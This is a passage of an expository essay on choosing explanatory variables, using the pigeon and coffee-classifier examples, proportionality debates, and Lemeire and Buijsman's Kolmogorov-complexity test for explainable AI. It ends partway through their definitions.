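# Description length as a test for the variables in an explanation, and the limits of Kolmogorov complexity

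## Choosing variables for an explanation

An explanation of an event relates it to some property of the circumstances. For example, a window broke because the stone was heavy, or a patient fainted because her blood pressure dropped. The same circumstances have many other properties, some more specific and some more general, and several of them usually give a true explanation too. Philosophers of science call the choice among these properties the variables problem, where a variable is a property that an explanation refers to. When the choice is about how much detail to include, they also use Brian Weatherson's term, the Goldilocks problem, because a variable can be too specific, too general or about right.

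Choosing variables is also a practical problem in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems intelligible to people. A program that labels photographs works on pixel values, but explaining its behaviour in terms of pixel values would help almost nobody, so researchers have to decide which more familiar terms to use to redescribe the inputs. Lemeire and Buijsman (2025), in *Defining and Evaluating the Degrees of Abstraction in Explanations with Kolmogorov Complexity*, proposed choosing them by description length, the number of bits needed to state something in a given code. They took their test cases from an older philosophical dispute about causal explanation.

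### The pigeon and the coffee cup

Most of that dispute concerns an example that the philosopher Stephen Yablo published in 1992. A trainer has taught a pigeon to peck at red targets of any shade and at no others. The pigeon sees a scarlet target and pecks. One can explain the peck by saying that the target was scarlet or that it was red. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, assumed that the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had fed or tickled it. On that assumption, a more general explanation is also true, namely that the pigeon pecked because it encountered something stimulating (a red target, food or a tickle).

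"Red" seems the best of these. "Scarlet" includes a detail that made no difference, and "something stimulating" leaves open whether the pigeon saw a target at all. The evidence for this preference is mostly the judgement of philosophers. *Proportionality* (2021), a Brains Blog post by the philosopher James Woodward, cites one series of experiments, by Lien and Cheng in 2000, which found that such considerations strongly influenced people's causal judgements. Woodward knew of no study that had asked people to compare the claims about red and scarlet.

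Lemeire and Buijsman pose the same puzzle for a convolutional neural network that has learned to recognise coffee in images. Suppose it correctly finds coffee in a photograph of a dark brown, foamy drink. Dark brown and foam seem to explain the result. If the network also accepts a lighter drink, "brown" fits its behaviour better than "dark brown". If it accepts a steaming cup and then a cup of a different shape, a very exact description of the first cup would make the network seem less general than it is. A flower drawn in the foam is no longer part of the explanation once the network accepts foam without one. "Rounded shapes" may fit all the accepted images, but it is probably too general to explain anything. Similarly, for a picture of a coffee cup beside a croissant, "food" or "medium-sized objects" is a worse explanation than "coffee cup" and "croissant".

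### Variables as sets of inputs

To compare variables formally, Lemeire and Buijsman turn them into sets. Take a classifier *b* that returns 1 ("coffee") or 0 ("no coffee") for each input *x* in a collection *X* of possible inputs. The inputs for which it returns 1 form the positive set:

*S_b* = { *x* ∈ *X* : *b*(*x*) = 1 }

The indicator function of a set returns 1 for its members and 0 for everything else, so *b* is the indicator function of *S_b*. Variables are also represented as sets. "Brown" is the set of all brown inputs, and its indicator function tests whether an input is brown. The pigeon example fits this description if an input is a whole situation (a target of some colour, food or no food, tickling or no tickling) and *b* returns 1 when the pigeon pecks.

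Variable *A* is more abstract than variable *B* if every situation that has *B* also has *A*, but not the reverse. For example, red is more abstract than scarlet, and stimulating is more abstract than red. Many pairs cannot be ranked this way. Neither red nor square is more abstract than the other, because some red things are not square and some square things are not red.

An explanation of one output then amounts to a sufficient condition. If the classifier returned 1 for a particular *x*, an explanation *G* describes a set *S_G* with

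*x* ∈ *S_G* ⊆ *S_b*

so that *x* has the property in question and every input with that property gets the output 1. This already excludes some bad explanations. "The target was coloured" fails, because the pigeon ignores blue targets. But the condition allows everything from the set that contains only *x*, which explains nothing beyond the single case, up to *S_b* itself, which may amount to "the network answers coffee for whatever it answers coffee for". Scarlet, red and stimulating all pass. Two decisions remain, how large *S_G* should be and which variables should describe it.

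The translation into sets is limiting because a set only sorts inputs into members and non-members, and a sufficient condition applies only to the members. Philosophers who study causal explanation usually also want to know what would have happened if the property had been absent, which can depend a good deal on what takes its place.

### Proportionality

Yablo's answer to the puzzle was that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with enough detail to bring the effect about and no more. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, restates the exact definition. It uses the relation between a determinable, such as being red, and its determinates, the more specific ways of having it, such as being scarlet. A property *C* is proportional to an effect *E* when two conditions hold:

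- for any determinable of *C*, if it had been present without *C*, *E* would not have happened;
- for any determinate of *C*, if *C* had been present without it, *E* would still have happened.

Red meets both conditions, because the pigeon would not have pecked at a coloured target that was not red, but would have pecked at a red target that was not scarlet. Scarlet fails the first condition, since the pigeon would also have pecked at another shade of red. "Coloured" fails the second. Whether "something stimulating" is the proportional cause depends on whether a disjunction, a property of the form "this or that", counts as a determinable of its parts. If it does, red fails the first condition, because food without a red target would have produced the peck, and "something stimulating" is the proportional cause instead. The usual view is that a disjunction does not count, since being red is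 hardly a specific *way* of being red-or-tickled, but the definition itself does not include that restriction.

Woodward applied the idea to interventionism, the theory that *X* causes *Y* when some intervention on *X* would change *Y*. An intervention is an idealised manipulation that sets *X* and can affect *Y* only through *X*. This requirement for causation is weak. The variable with the values "scarlet" and "not scarlet" meets it, because painting the target blue is an intervention that would have stopped the pecking. Proportionality is an extra standard for ranking explanations that already meet the requirement.

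His 2010 version of the standard had two clauses. The explanation should (a) convey accurate information about the conditions under which the effect would have been different, and (b) convey only that, so that any alternative state of the cause would have changed the effect. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" satisfies both. One with the values "scarlet" and "not scarlet" violates (a), since it suggests that crimson would have stopped the pigeon from pecking. A variable with a separate value for every shade violates (b), because scarlet and maroon are different values with the same result.

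Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober objected to clause (b) with a case from arithmetic. Suppose *Y* depends on *X* through a function that gives *Y* = 6 both for *X* = 3 and for *X* = 22. If *X* was in fact 3, then *X* = 3 caused *Y* = 6, and it seems wrong to criticize that claim because 22 would have had the same effect. Woodward agreed and replaced the standard. Under the new one, when rival explanations of the same effect meet the minimum, we should prefer, other things being equal, the one that more fully exhibits the pattern on which the effect depends. An explanation can fall short by asserting a dependence that does not exist (falsity) or by leaving out one that does (omission). Proportionality comes in degrees because an explanation can omit more or less. The Brains Blog post applies the ideas of falsity and omission to the pigeon example, where "the target was some colour or another"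 fails by falsity and "scarlet" by omission.

Lemeire and Buijsman summarise this position a little differently, saying that the scarlet explanation is partly false because it implies that the pigeon stops pecking when scarlet is set to 0. Woodward discusses a stricter definition of causation on which they would be right, but he generally works with the weaker one and is inclined to call the scarlet claim true but incomplete. He also draws a consequence that their summary omits. An explanation could use a variable with a value for each shade, and map every red shade to pecking and every other shade to not pecking. By the revised standard it would be exactly as good as "red", because it is wordier but still complete and correct, so proportionality permits the coarser variable without requiring it.

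### The objection from disjunctive causes

Franklin-Hall argued, against the 2010 version, that proportionality either fails to choose or chooses badly. She began with a variable that has just two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at one and not at the other, so the values of the cause match the values of the effect one to one, and both clauses hold to the letter. "The target was scarlet rather than cyan" therefore does as well as "red rather than not red". The trick works for any event that has a cause in the interventionist sense. Describe what preceded the event in as much detail as you like, pair it with some equally detailed circumstance in which the event would not have happened, and the result is a proportional variable at the lowest level of description. (Such a variable has gaps, since a green target has neither value. The set treatment cannot express it: everything outside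 the set of scarlet inputs counts as not scarlet.)

The obvious repair, requiring what she calls exhaustivity, favours variables that are too wide. It requires the values of the cause variable to cover, together, all the circumstances that could bring about the event or its absence. This favours "red", because red and not red cover all the colours, while scarlet and cyan cover only two. But it favours even more a variable that takes its first value if the pigeon sees a red target, receives food, gets a tickle or has its cerebellum electrically stimulated, and its second value if none of these happens. Every event that can come about in several ways has an explanation of this kind. Ecologists say that there are few rabbits because foxes multiplied the year before. None of them cites the single condition that an exhaustive explanation would require, which holds if foxes multiplied, a flood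 or hunters came, influenza broke out, or an earthquake buried the warrens.

She then tried to limit exhaustivity with stability, another virtue that Woodward had recommended. A causal relationship is more stable the fewer background conditions it needs. Red targets work only in the light and only if the nerves from the pigeon's eye are intact, and food has its own requirements. The disjunctive cause needs all of these conditions together, so it is less stable than "red". But the two virtues need not balance at some intermediate variable, because each disjunct can include the background conditions it requires ("red target and light and intact nerves, or food and moving air, or ..."). The resulting variable depends on no background conditions. It is proportional, exhaustive and as stable as a law of physics, yet no scientist would use it.

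Franklin-Hall attributes the problem to the fact that interventionism lets anything with at least two values serve as a variable, so some further limit is needed. The limit could be metaphysical, such as David Lewis's distinction between natural and other properties, though she suspects this would only reproduce the properties scientists already use. It could also be pragmatic, such as a preference for variables that people can manipulate. An outright ban on disjunctive variables is problematic because, as she notes, whether a variable is disjunctive depends on the language used to describe it.

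### Abstract, but still specific

In *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, the philosopher Thomas Blanchard (2020) argues that interventionism can meet the objection with its own resources. For interventionists, an explanation aims to identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. "Red" identifies every such intervention that "scarlet rather than cyan" does, and more. But "something stimulating" misses some that "red" identifies. We learn from "red" that changing only the target's colour would have prevented the peck. We can't infer this from "something stimulating", which leaves open that the cause was a tickle, in which case repainting the target would have achieved nothing.

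The difference lies in how the added circumstances relate to the original ones. Other colours are *alternatives* to scarlet, because a target that is cyan or crimson all over cannot also be scarlet. Tickling is *distinct* from the colour of the target, meaning that every combination of the two is possible. Alternatives correspond to sets of inputs that do not overlap, while for two distinct variables there can be inputs in both sets, in either one alone, and in neither.

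Blanchard builds two principles on this, both with an "other things being equal" clause. Under his version of exhaustivity, an explanation is better if it covers more alternatives, but covering distinct circumstances does not make it better. This principle ranks "red" above "scarlet rather than cyan" but does not rank "red" against "something stimulating". His second principle, Specificity, decides that case. Suppose that a variable *X*₁ takes the value 1 exactly when at least one of *X*₂, *X*₃, ..., *X*ₙ does, and that changing *X*₂ alone would have changed the outcome, whereas changing any of the others alone would not. Then an explanation that cites *X*₂ is better than one that cites *X*₁. Nobody had fed or tickled the pigeon, so only a change in the target would have made a difference, and "red" is a better explanation than "something stimulating".

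Specificity does not rank "scarlet" above "red", even though red is equivalent to "scarlet or some other shade of red", because of the values Blanchard chooses for the extra variable. It takes the value 1 for the other reds and 0 for colours that are not red. Setting it to 0 turns the target green, say, and the pecking stops. So changing the extra variable would also have altered the outcome, and the principle does not apply.

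He gets matching results for a window that breaks when Suzy throws a rock at 3.8 metres per second, when any speed above 3 would have broken it. "She threw a rock faster than 3 metres per second" is a better explanation than one that gives the exact speed, because other speeds are alternatives to it. It is also better than "she threw a rock faster than 3 metres per second or a bomb went off", because bombs and rocks are distinct.

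Lemeire and Buijsman condense all this into the rule that one should choose the most abstract variable that is still specific in comparison with less abstract ones. They call a variable *e*₁ more specific than *e*₂ if *e*₂ is a function of *e*₁ and some further variables, and varying those further variables changes neither *e*₁ nor the result of the explanation. Red is more specific than "something stimulating" because one can add or withdraw food without changing the target's colour, and the pigeon pecks as long as the target is red. Scarlet is not more specific than red, since a target that changes to another shade of red is no longer scarlet. The condensed rule leaves out the interventions and the contrast values and mainly tests whether the disjuncts can vary independently.

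### Redow and bright colours

Now change the training, so that the pigeon pecks at red targets and at yellow ones. Lemeire and Buijsman invent the word "redow" for "red or yellow", an artificial predicate of the same family as Nelson Goodman's "grue". The pigeon sees a red target and pecks. One can describe the behaviour with two explanations joined by "or" (it pecked because the target was red, or it pecked because the target was yellow), or with a single one (it pecked because the target was redow). They find the pair of explanations clearly preferable. The rule that they attribute to Blanchard gives the opposite result:

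1. Every red target is redow, and a yellow target is redow without being red. Redow is therefore more abstract than red.
2. Redow is a function of red and one further variable, yellow.
3. For red to be more specific than redow, varying yellow would have to leave red unchanged. It does not, since a target that becomes yellow is no longer red.
4. Moving from red to redow therefore loses no specificity, and the rule selects the more abstract variable, redow.

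Their wording is a paraphrase, so the case is worth checking against Blanchard's own principles. The explanation "red rather than not red" now does badly, because it wrongly implies that a yellow target would have stopped the pecking. Narrowing the contrast to "red rather than blue" avoids this error, but exhaustivity then favours redow, which also gives the right answer for yellow and green, both alternatives to red and blue.

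That leaves Specificity, whose result depends on the values given to the variable for yellow. If they are "yellow" and "some colour that is neither red nor yellow", following Blanchard's treatment of the shades of red, then setting the variable to the second value stops the pecking, and Specificity does not favour red over redow. If they are simply "yellow" and "not yellow", the variable is already at "not yellow", and the only possible change, to yellow, leaves the pigeon pecking. Specificity would then favour red over redow, as one might wish. But the same plain coding applied to the original pigeon, with the values "another shade of red" and "anything else", would favour scarlet over red, which is the problem the theory set out to solve. Lemeire and Buijsman are therefore right about where Blanchard's view leads.

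A second case stops anyone from concluding that disjunctions of colours are always bad. This pigeon responds to a range of colours, red, orange and yellow among them, that have their brightness in common. Lemeire and Buijsman compare "it pecked because the target was bright red or bright orange or bright yellow" with "it pecked because the target was brightly coloured". Here the single variable seems better. (The comparison is fair only if the list stands for all the bright colours. If the pigeon ignored bright blue, "brightly coloured" would not be a sufficient condition.)

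Brightness and redow (red or yellow) are both equivalent to a disjunction of mutually exclusive colours. A test that checks only whether the disjuncts are distinct or alternative therefore cannot separate them, and Blanchard's principles recommend both. Lemeire and Buijsman distinguish them by whether the variable can also be defined without a disjunction. The HSV system describes a colour by its hue, saturation and value, where value is a single number for brightness, so one threshold on that number can pick out the bright colours. They know of no such single measure for redow, and checking whether a target is redow requires looking for red and then for yellow. Formally, they propose that a good variable cannot be split into less abstract variables without making the description longer.

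### What an interventionist could reply

Blanchard could accept the verdict on redow and deny that it is a mistake. If someone asks what would have kept this pigeon from pecking, the right answer is "a target that was neither red nor yellow", not "a target that was not red". "Redow" is an ugly word, but it correctly separates the targets the pigeon pecks at from those it doesn't. Blanchard and his critics would then be disagreeing about what explanations are for. Lemeire and Buijsman's definition requires only a sufficient condition, and being red is sufficient, so an explanation of why the pigeon pecked at a red target need not mention yellow. Blanchard explicitly distinguishes his view from a search for sufficient conditions, so part of the case against redow rests on a definition of explanation that he does not share.

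He could add that the two parties are answering different questions. He restricts his principles to single events, and he thinks a list of all the ways pecking comes about can properly answer a question about a general pattern, such as why pigeons peck. The pair of explanations joined by "or" looks more like an answer to the general question of what this pigeon pecks at than to the question of why it pecked just now at a target everyone could see was red.

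Some of the discomfort with redow may also come from picturing a different set-up, in which the cage has a red lamp and a yellow lamp that the experimenter switches separately, and the pigeon pecks whenever either is lit. The lamps are then distinct variables. If only the red one was on, Specificity ranks "the red lamp was on" above "a redow lamp was on", which matches intuition. The trouble arises only with a single target that has one colour at a time, which is the case Lemeire and Buijsman describe.

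Woodward answered the original objection about lumping by distinguishing between variables and the values of one variable. Target colour, tickling and stimulation of the brain can each vary while the others stay fixed, and a blindfold can disable the route from colour to pecking while leaving the route from tickling intact. A causal graph with three arrows shows these facts, which a graph with one lumped variable hides. That is a good reason to reject "something stimulating", but it does not apply to redow. Red and yellow are values of a single variable, the colour of the target, so merging them hides no independent variation. Even if further training could extinguish the response to yellow and spare the response to red, the two would not count as separate causes under Woodward's condition. He treats distinct routes as requiring distinct variables, and the redness and yellowness of one target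 are not distinct.

His revised standard does let him avoid using redow. He can cite the target's colour, with the values "red", "yellow" and "other", and add that the pigeon pecks at the first two. This explanation and the one that uses redow both show the full pattern of dependence, so they are equally good by this standard. But "brightly coloured" and the list of bright colours are also equally good by this standard. Woodward accepts that an overly fine-grained variable is "less efficient or economical" but does not count this against the explanation. Blanchard is less sure, and doubts that Shapiro and Sober's example should make anyone give up the view that "red" is a better explanation than the full colour chart. If economy does count, a theory of explanation needs a way to measure it, and the measure has to give different results for redow and for brightness, even though both can be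 defined using "or".

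## What Kolmogorov complexity measures

Lemeire and Buijsman measure economy by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed this measure in the 1960s. They defined it for strings of bits, so applying it to a variable such as "red" takes a further step.

### Programs and their lengths

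A string is a finite sequence of 0s and 1s. Any computer file is a string, whether it holds a photograph or a novel. A program is a string that a machine reads as instructions. The machine in the definition is an idealised computer with unlimited memory and time. It is also universal, which means it can simulate any other such machine after reading a description of it. An ordinary laptop would be universal if its memory could grow without limit. A program halts if it eventually stops. Some programs never halt, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number, and these do not count as descriptions of any string.

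Fix one universal machine *U*, and write *l*(*p*) for the length of a program *p* in bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of *x* is the length of the shortest program that makes *U* output *x* and halt:

*K*(*x*) = min { *l*(*p*) : *U*(*p*) = *x* }

Choosing a different universal machine changes *K*(*x*) by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the string.

Many authors, among them Grünwald and Vitányi (2010), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, also require programs to be self-delimiting, so that the machine can tell where a program ends without a separate marker. The machine can then correctly read two programs written one after the other. Self-delimiting programs are slightly longer. A number *n* takes about log *n* bits in ordinary binary and about log *n* + 2 log log *n* bits in self-delimiting form (all logarithms here are to base 2). *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining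 AI* (2026) uses the plain version, which lacks the requirement. For most purposes the difference is too small to matter.

Lemeire and Buijsman illustrate the definition with two strings of 1,000 bits. One begins 01111000011001100111 and has no pattern. The other repeats "0001" 250 times. A program for the repetitive string needs a repeat instruction, the number 250 (8 bits) and the pattern (4 bits). The instruction may take dozens of bits, depending on the machine, but the total is far below 1,000. Repeating the pattern a million times would add only about a dozen bits, because only the number gets longer. For the patternless string, the shortest program contains the whole string and an instruction to print it, so *K* is around 1,000. Every string can be printed this way, so *K* is never much greater than the string's length.

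A string can look patternless and still have a short program. The first 1,000 binary digits of π look like coin tosses, but one fixed program can compute any number of digits of π. Specifying 1,000 digits adds about 17 bits to that program, by Grünwald and Vitányi's formula. Calling a string "patternless" therefore means that it has no short program, which is a stronger claim than that nobody has noticed a pattern. No general method can establish that a string has no short program.

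### Most strings have no short program

Almost all strings are patternless in this sense, and one can prove it by counting. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits. There are two programs of one bit, four of two bits, eight of three bits and so on, which makes fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits. Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string itself. In general, the fraction of strings that can be shortened by more than *c* bits is below 2⁻ᶜ. For *c* = 100, this is less than one string in 10³⁰.

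The argument works for any machine and any method of compression, because it uses only the fact that short programs are scarce. It also lets us use compression to test claims about where a string came from. If someone claims that a 1,000-bit string came from tossing a fair coin, and the string has a program shorter than 900 bits, then either the claim is false or something extremely improbable happened. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap between a string's length and its complexity as a statistic for testing such claims. We have to choose the machine before seeing the string, because otherwise we could pick one with a special short code for it.

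### Functions and sets

To extend Kolmogorov complexity from strings to variables, Lemeire and Buijsman first define the complexity of a function. If *b* assigns 0 or 1 to each *x* in *X*, *K*(*b*) is the length of the shortest program that returns *b*(*x*) for every such *x*. The complexity of a set is then the complexity of its indicator function, so the program only has to test whether an input belongs to the set, not list the members.

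Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 1 to 1,000. The indicator function's outputs, written in order, form a string of 1,000 bits. For the multiples of four, the string repeats "0001", and the test is short because it only has to divide by four and check that nothing is left over. The patternless string also gives the outputs for some set of numbers, but those numbers have nothing in common, so their test has to contain the whole string. Every string of 1,000 bits corresponds to exactly one set, so the counting argument applies to sets too, and most sets have no description much shorter than the full list of outputs.

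This explains why a simple set can have mostly complex subsets. The test for the set of all 1,000 numbers is trivial because it always answers 1. A test for a randomly chosen half of them needs about 1,000 bits. A test for the other half also needs about 1,000 bits, unless one already has a program for the first half and can simply reverse its answers.

A simple set can also have mostly complex members. To test whether something belongs to the set of all 1,000-bit strings, a program only has to check its length, but nearly every member takes about 1,000 bits to describe. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) show in *Algorithmic statistics* that removing just one patternless string from the set's 2¹⁰⁰⁰ members raises the set's complexity from a few bits to about 1,000, because the test now has to recognise that string in order to reject it. The size of a set is therefore a poor guide to its complexity.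 A variable can likewise be much simpler than the things it describes. A photograph of something red may take millions of bits to describe, while the test for red may be a short piece of code that checks hues, and *K*("red") is the length of that test.

Grünwald and Vitányi use another convention for finite sets, in which *K*(*S*) is the length of the shortest program that lists all the members and halts. If *X* is finite and fixed in advance, the two conventions nearly agree, because a program can run the test on every input and list those that pass. They diverge when *X* is infinite. The even numbers have a short test, but no program can list them all and halt. Even when a set is finite, the test alone gives a program no way to determine when it has listed the last member.

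### Describing one thing with the help of another

The conditional complexity *K*(*y*|*x*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *y* when given *x* as input. If *y* is *x* written backwards, *K*(*y*|*x*) is only a few bits, however complex *x* is. If *x* and *y* come from separate series of coin tosses, *x* almost certainly doesn't help, and *K*(*y*|*x*) is close to the length of *y*.

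For sets, the reduction in description length comes from shared code. A program that recognises red images has to work out hues from pixel values. A program that recognises yellow images needs the same procedure with different limits, so the description of "yellow" is much shorter if the program for "red" is already available. Lemeire and Buijsman rely on this reuse when they calculate the combined description length of several variables.

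The rule for adding up is the additivity of complexity. Let *K*(*x*, *y*) be the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* and *y* as a pair, and let *x*\* be a shortest program for *x*. Then, up to a constant,

*K*(*x*, *y*) = *K*(*x*) + *K*(*y*|*x*\*)

One half of this is easy to prove. A program for the pair can run *x*\* to get *x*, then use *x*\* to produce *y*, so the pair never needs more bits than the right-hand side plus a few to join the two programs. The other half is that no program for the pair can be noticeably shorter, and Grünwald and Vitányi call its proof difficult. The order of the pair makes no real difference, so *K*(*y*) + *K*(*x*|*y*\*) gives the same total.

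The rule conditions on *x*\* because *x*\* contains slightly more information than *x*. Running *x*\* gives *x*, and its length is *K*(*x*), which cannot in general be computed from *x* alone. Suppose *y* is the number *K*(*x*). Describing the pair then takes only a constant number of bits more than describing *x*, because *x*\* supplies both. But for some strings of length *n*, getting *K*(*x*) from *x* alone takes almost log *n* bits, so using *x* in place of *x*\* would make the right-hand side too large by about that amount. The original version of the rule, which Kolmogorov and Leonid Levin proved for plain complexity, has an error of this logarithmic size.

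Two quantities *f*(*x*) and *g*(*x*) are equal up to a constant over a family of objects if there is one number *c* such that they differ by at most *c* for every *x* in the family. In the additivity rule, the family is all pairs of finite strings, and *c* depends only on the machine. For strings that repeat "0001" *n* times, with *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, *K*(*x*) equals *K*(*n*) up to a constant, because one fixed program converts *n* into the string and another converts it back. *K*(*x*) and the length of *x* are not equal up to a constant over this family, because each repetition adds four bits to the length and usually almost nothing to the complexity.

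The phrase "up to a constant" is empty for a single object, because any two numbers differ by some constant. The complexity of the repetitive 1,000-bit string, for example, equals both 1,000 and zero up to a constant. Lemeire and Buijsman nevertheless apply this kind of equality to single sets, such as the set for "something stimulating". Such a claim has content only if one specifies a family of objects for which the same constant holds, or fixes a machine and states how many bits count as negligible.

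### Entropy and running time

Kolmogorov complexity is easy to confuse with Shannon entropy, which also measures information in bits. Entropy belongs to a source, something that emits messages with known probabilities. If the source emits message *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy is

*H* = Σ *p*(*x*) log (1/*p*(*x*))

and the best code needs, on average, between *H* and *H* + 1 bits per message. A fair coin tossed 1,000 times is a source with an entropy of 1,000 bits. The patternless string and the repetition of "0001" are equally likely results, each with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, though their complexities are far apart. Now take a source that emits one of these two strings, each with probability one half. Its entropy is 1 bit, because a receiver who has both strings on file needs to know only which one it was. The patternless string still has a complexity of about 1,000.

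Grünwald and Vitányi show that if a program can compute the probabilities of the messages from a source, the average Kolmogorov complexity of those messages is at least the source's entropy, and exceeds it by at most the complexity of the probability distribution plus a constant. The two measures are therefore close on average when the source is simple. Kolmogorov wanted a measure for individual objects because some objects have no obvious source. He wrote that probabilities suit a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but that it is unclear how to use them to measure the information in a novel. A variable such as "red" is more like the novel, because nobody draws it at random from a known distribution of concepts.

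*K* also ignores running time. A program of 100 bits counts as a better description than one of 200 bits even if it takes a billion years longer to finish. This matters for pseudorandom generators, which are short programs that expand a random seed into a much longer sequence. With a seed of 256 bits, a million bits of output have a complexity of at most a few hundred bits plus the length of the generator. Yet cryptographers believe that some generators produce output that no practical test can distinguish from coin tosses, where "practical" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Finzi and colleagues conclude that *K* does not measure what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. *K* could also assign a very low complexity to a variable that nobody would have time to apply.

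### Separating regularity from noise

A more basic difficulty in using *K* to judge explanations is that it counts randomness as well as structure. A patternless string has the highest complexity for its length, but it contains nothing to explain. The computer scientist Moshe Koppel, whom Vereshchagin and Shen quote, described a random object as "maximally complex but completely lacking in structure". Real data usually mix structure and randomness. In Grünwald and Vitányi's example, a record of astronomical observations contains both the effects of the law of gravity and measurement errors, and *K* adds up the bits for both.

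Kolmogorov's remedy, which he presented in talks in 1974, was to describe a string in two parts. The first describes a finite set *S* that contains *x*. The second gives the position of *x* in a list of the members of *S*, which takes about log |*S*| bits, where |*S*| is the number of members. So, for some constant *c*,

*K*(*x*) ≤ *K*(*S*) + log |*S*| + *c*

The set is supposed to capture the string's regularity, and the string's position in the set, or index, is supposed to capture the noise. Any string belongs to many sets, so the theory needs a way to choose among them. A string *x* is typical of a set *S* if, given *S*, no description of *x* is much shorter than its index. In that case *x* has no regularities beyond those that all or nearly all members of *S* share. *S* is optimal for *x* if the description of *S* and the index together are as short as the shortest description of *x*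 of any kind, up to a constant. A shortest program for an optimal set is an algorithmic sufficient statistic of *x*. It is minimal if no other optimal set has a shorter program.

Suppose a biased coin lands on 1 a quarter of the time. In 1,000 tosses it gives 250 ones, 25 of them in the first 100 tosses, and the string *x* of results has no other regularity. The table compares five sets that contain *x*. The figures are rounded and exclude fixed overheads and the bits needed to state that there were 1,000 tosses.

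| Set containing *x* | Bits for the set | Bits for the index | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 1,000 bits | almost none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Strings with 250 ones | 10 | 806 | 816 |
| Strings with 250 ones and the same first 100 bits as *x* | 91 | 725 | 816 |
| Only *x* itself | 816 | 0 | 816 |
| Strings with 250 ones, except one other patternless member | 816 | 806 | 1,622 |

Using the set of all strings ignores the coin's bias and makes the total 184 bits longer than the minimum of 816. Three sets reach that minimum. Of these, the set of strings with 250 ones has the shortest description, so the program for it is the minimal sufficient statistic. It records only the number of ones. Fixing the first 100 tosses moves 81 bits of accidental detail from the index into the set's description, much as an explanation of the coffee network's answer might include the flower in the foam.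 The last set shows that typicality is not enough. *x* is as typical of it as of the full set of strings with 250 ones, but its description has to spell out a string unrelated to *x*.

The repetition of "0001" also has 250 ones, but it is not typical of the strings that do. Its index would take up to 806 bits, while a few dozen are enough for the whole string. (Grünwald and Vitányi say that the corresponding set is still optimal for a very regular string, in which all the ones come first. By their own definition it isn't, because the index alone is generally much longer than the shortest program for such a string.)

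Koppel called the length of the structural part the sophistication of a string. In one common version, it is the complexity of the simplest set of which the string is typical. The biased tosses have a sophistication of about 10 bits. Tosses of a fair coin have a sophistication close to zero, because they are typical of the set of all strings. The repetition of "0001" also has low sophistication, because its complexity is low. This fits the intuition that neither pure noise nor a trivial pattern needs much explanation. Strings of high sophistication do exist, and Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* shows that in some objects all the information is meaningful and none is random. But Vereshchagin and Shen show that random processes hardly ever produce strings with no simple model, and no one can prove that any particular string's sophistication exceeds a certain bound.

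Even when the description has two parts, its length does not always single out the set a person would choose. Vereshchagin and Shen consider a string made of a first part *u* followed by random bits. The natural model is the set of all strings of the same length that begin with *u*. But suppose a program lists all strings up to some level of complexity in the order it finds them, and then cuts the list into blocks. The block that contains the string can have the same size and complexity as the natural set, and so give an equally short description, though its members have little in common except roughly when the program found them.

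Vereshchagin and Shen try to exclude such sets by requiring that a short program that halts on every input can produce the set from the string. Roughly, the sets that pass are the classes of a simple partition, a rule that sorts strings into non-overlapping groups. This is close to the philosophers' picture of a variable with several values, such as colour, though Vereshchagin and Shen do not make the comparison. If this is right, a good set is one of several that the same short rule defines, and a low bit count alone does not guarantee that.

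Finzi and colleagues also change the split between structure and noise, by limiting running time. Among the programs that model a source within a given time, they choose the one that minimises the program's length plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data with it. They call that program's length epiplexity and use it to measure structure, while the remaining bits count as noise. For an observer limited to practical running times, the output of a good pseudorandom generator is almost entirely noise, even though that output has low Kolmogorov complexity.

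Lemeire and Buijsman apply *K* to the whole set that a variable stands for, without splitting its description in this way, so an arbitrary exception adds as much complexity as a regularity of the same length. Suppose a network accepts every red image and also fifty unrelated images that it has memorised. The fifty images make its positive set more complex, but an explanation can leave them out because it has to cover only part of that set. If the network instead rejects fifty red images for no discernible reason, "red" is no longer a sufficient condition. An explanation must then either list the exceptions, which takes many bits for each, or use a smaller set that avoids them.

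## A test for whether a variable decomposes

Lemeire and Buijsman state their proposal in five definitions, numbered 4 to 8 in their paper. Two determine whether a variable is a single unit, a third determines how many inputs an explanation should cover, and the last two determine which variables describe those inputs.

### The five definitions

As before, *K*(*S*) is the length of the shortest program that tests whether an input belongs to the set *S*. *S*\* denotes that program, and =⁺ denotes equality up to a constant.

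By definition 4, a set *S* is K-decomposable if it has different, non-empty subsets *S*₁ and *S*₂ such that

*S* = *S*₁ ∪ *S*₂ and *K*(*S*) =⁺ *K*(*S*₁) + *K*(*S*₂|*S*₁\*)

The test for the whole set is as long as the test for one part plus the extra code needed to test the other part when that code can reuse the first test.

By the additivity rule, the right-hand side is the length of the shortest program for both parts as a pair. (The rule concerns strings, but it also applies to sets if there are finitely many inputs, as there are for digital images of a fixed size, because the answers of the test then form a string.) The shortest program for the whole can never be noticeably longer than the one for the pair, since joining the two tests with "or" gives a test for the whole. So the definition tests whether the parts need a longer program than the whole. They do if the division needs information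 that the whole doesn't, such as the position of a dividing line.

Definition 5 calls a variable *V* uniform if its set *S_V* is not K-decomposable.

Definition 6 calls an explanation *G* of the output for *x* optimal if

*x* ∈ *S_G* ⊆ *S_b*, where *S_G* is a maximal set that is not K-decomposable

Here *S_b* is again the positive set, the inputs for which the classifier returns 1. The goal is to find a uniform set that contains *x*, lies inside *S_b* and is as large as possible. A larger set makes the explanation more general, and requiring uniformity is supposed to exclude anything irrelevant to *x*. The set {*x*} is always a candidate, because it has only one non-empty subset and so cannot decompose.

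Definition 7 does for intersections what definition 4 does for unions. A set *S* is K-composable if there are sets *S*₁ and *S*₂, neither containing the other, such that

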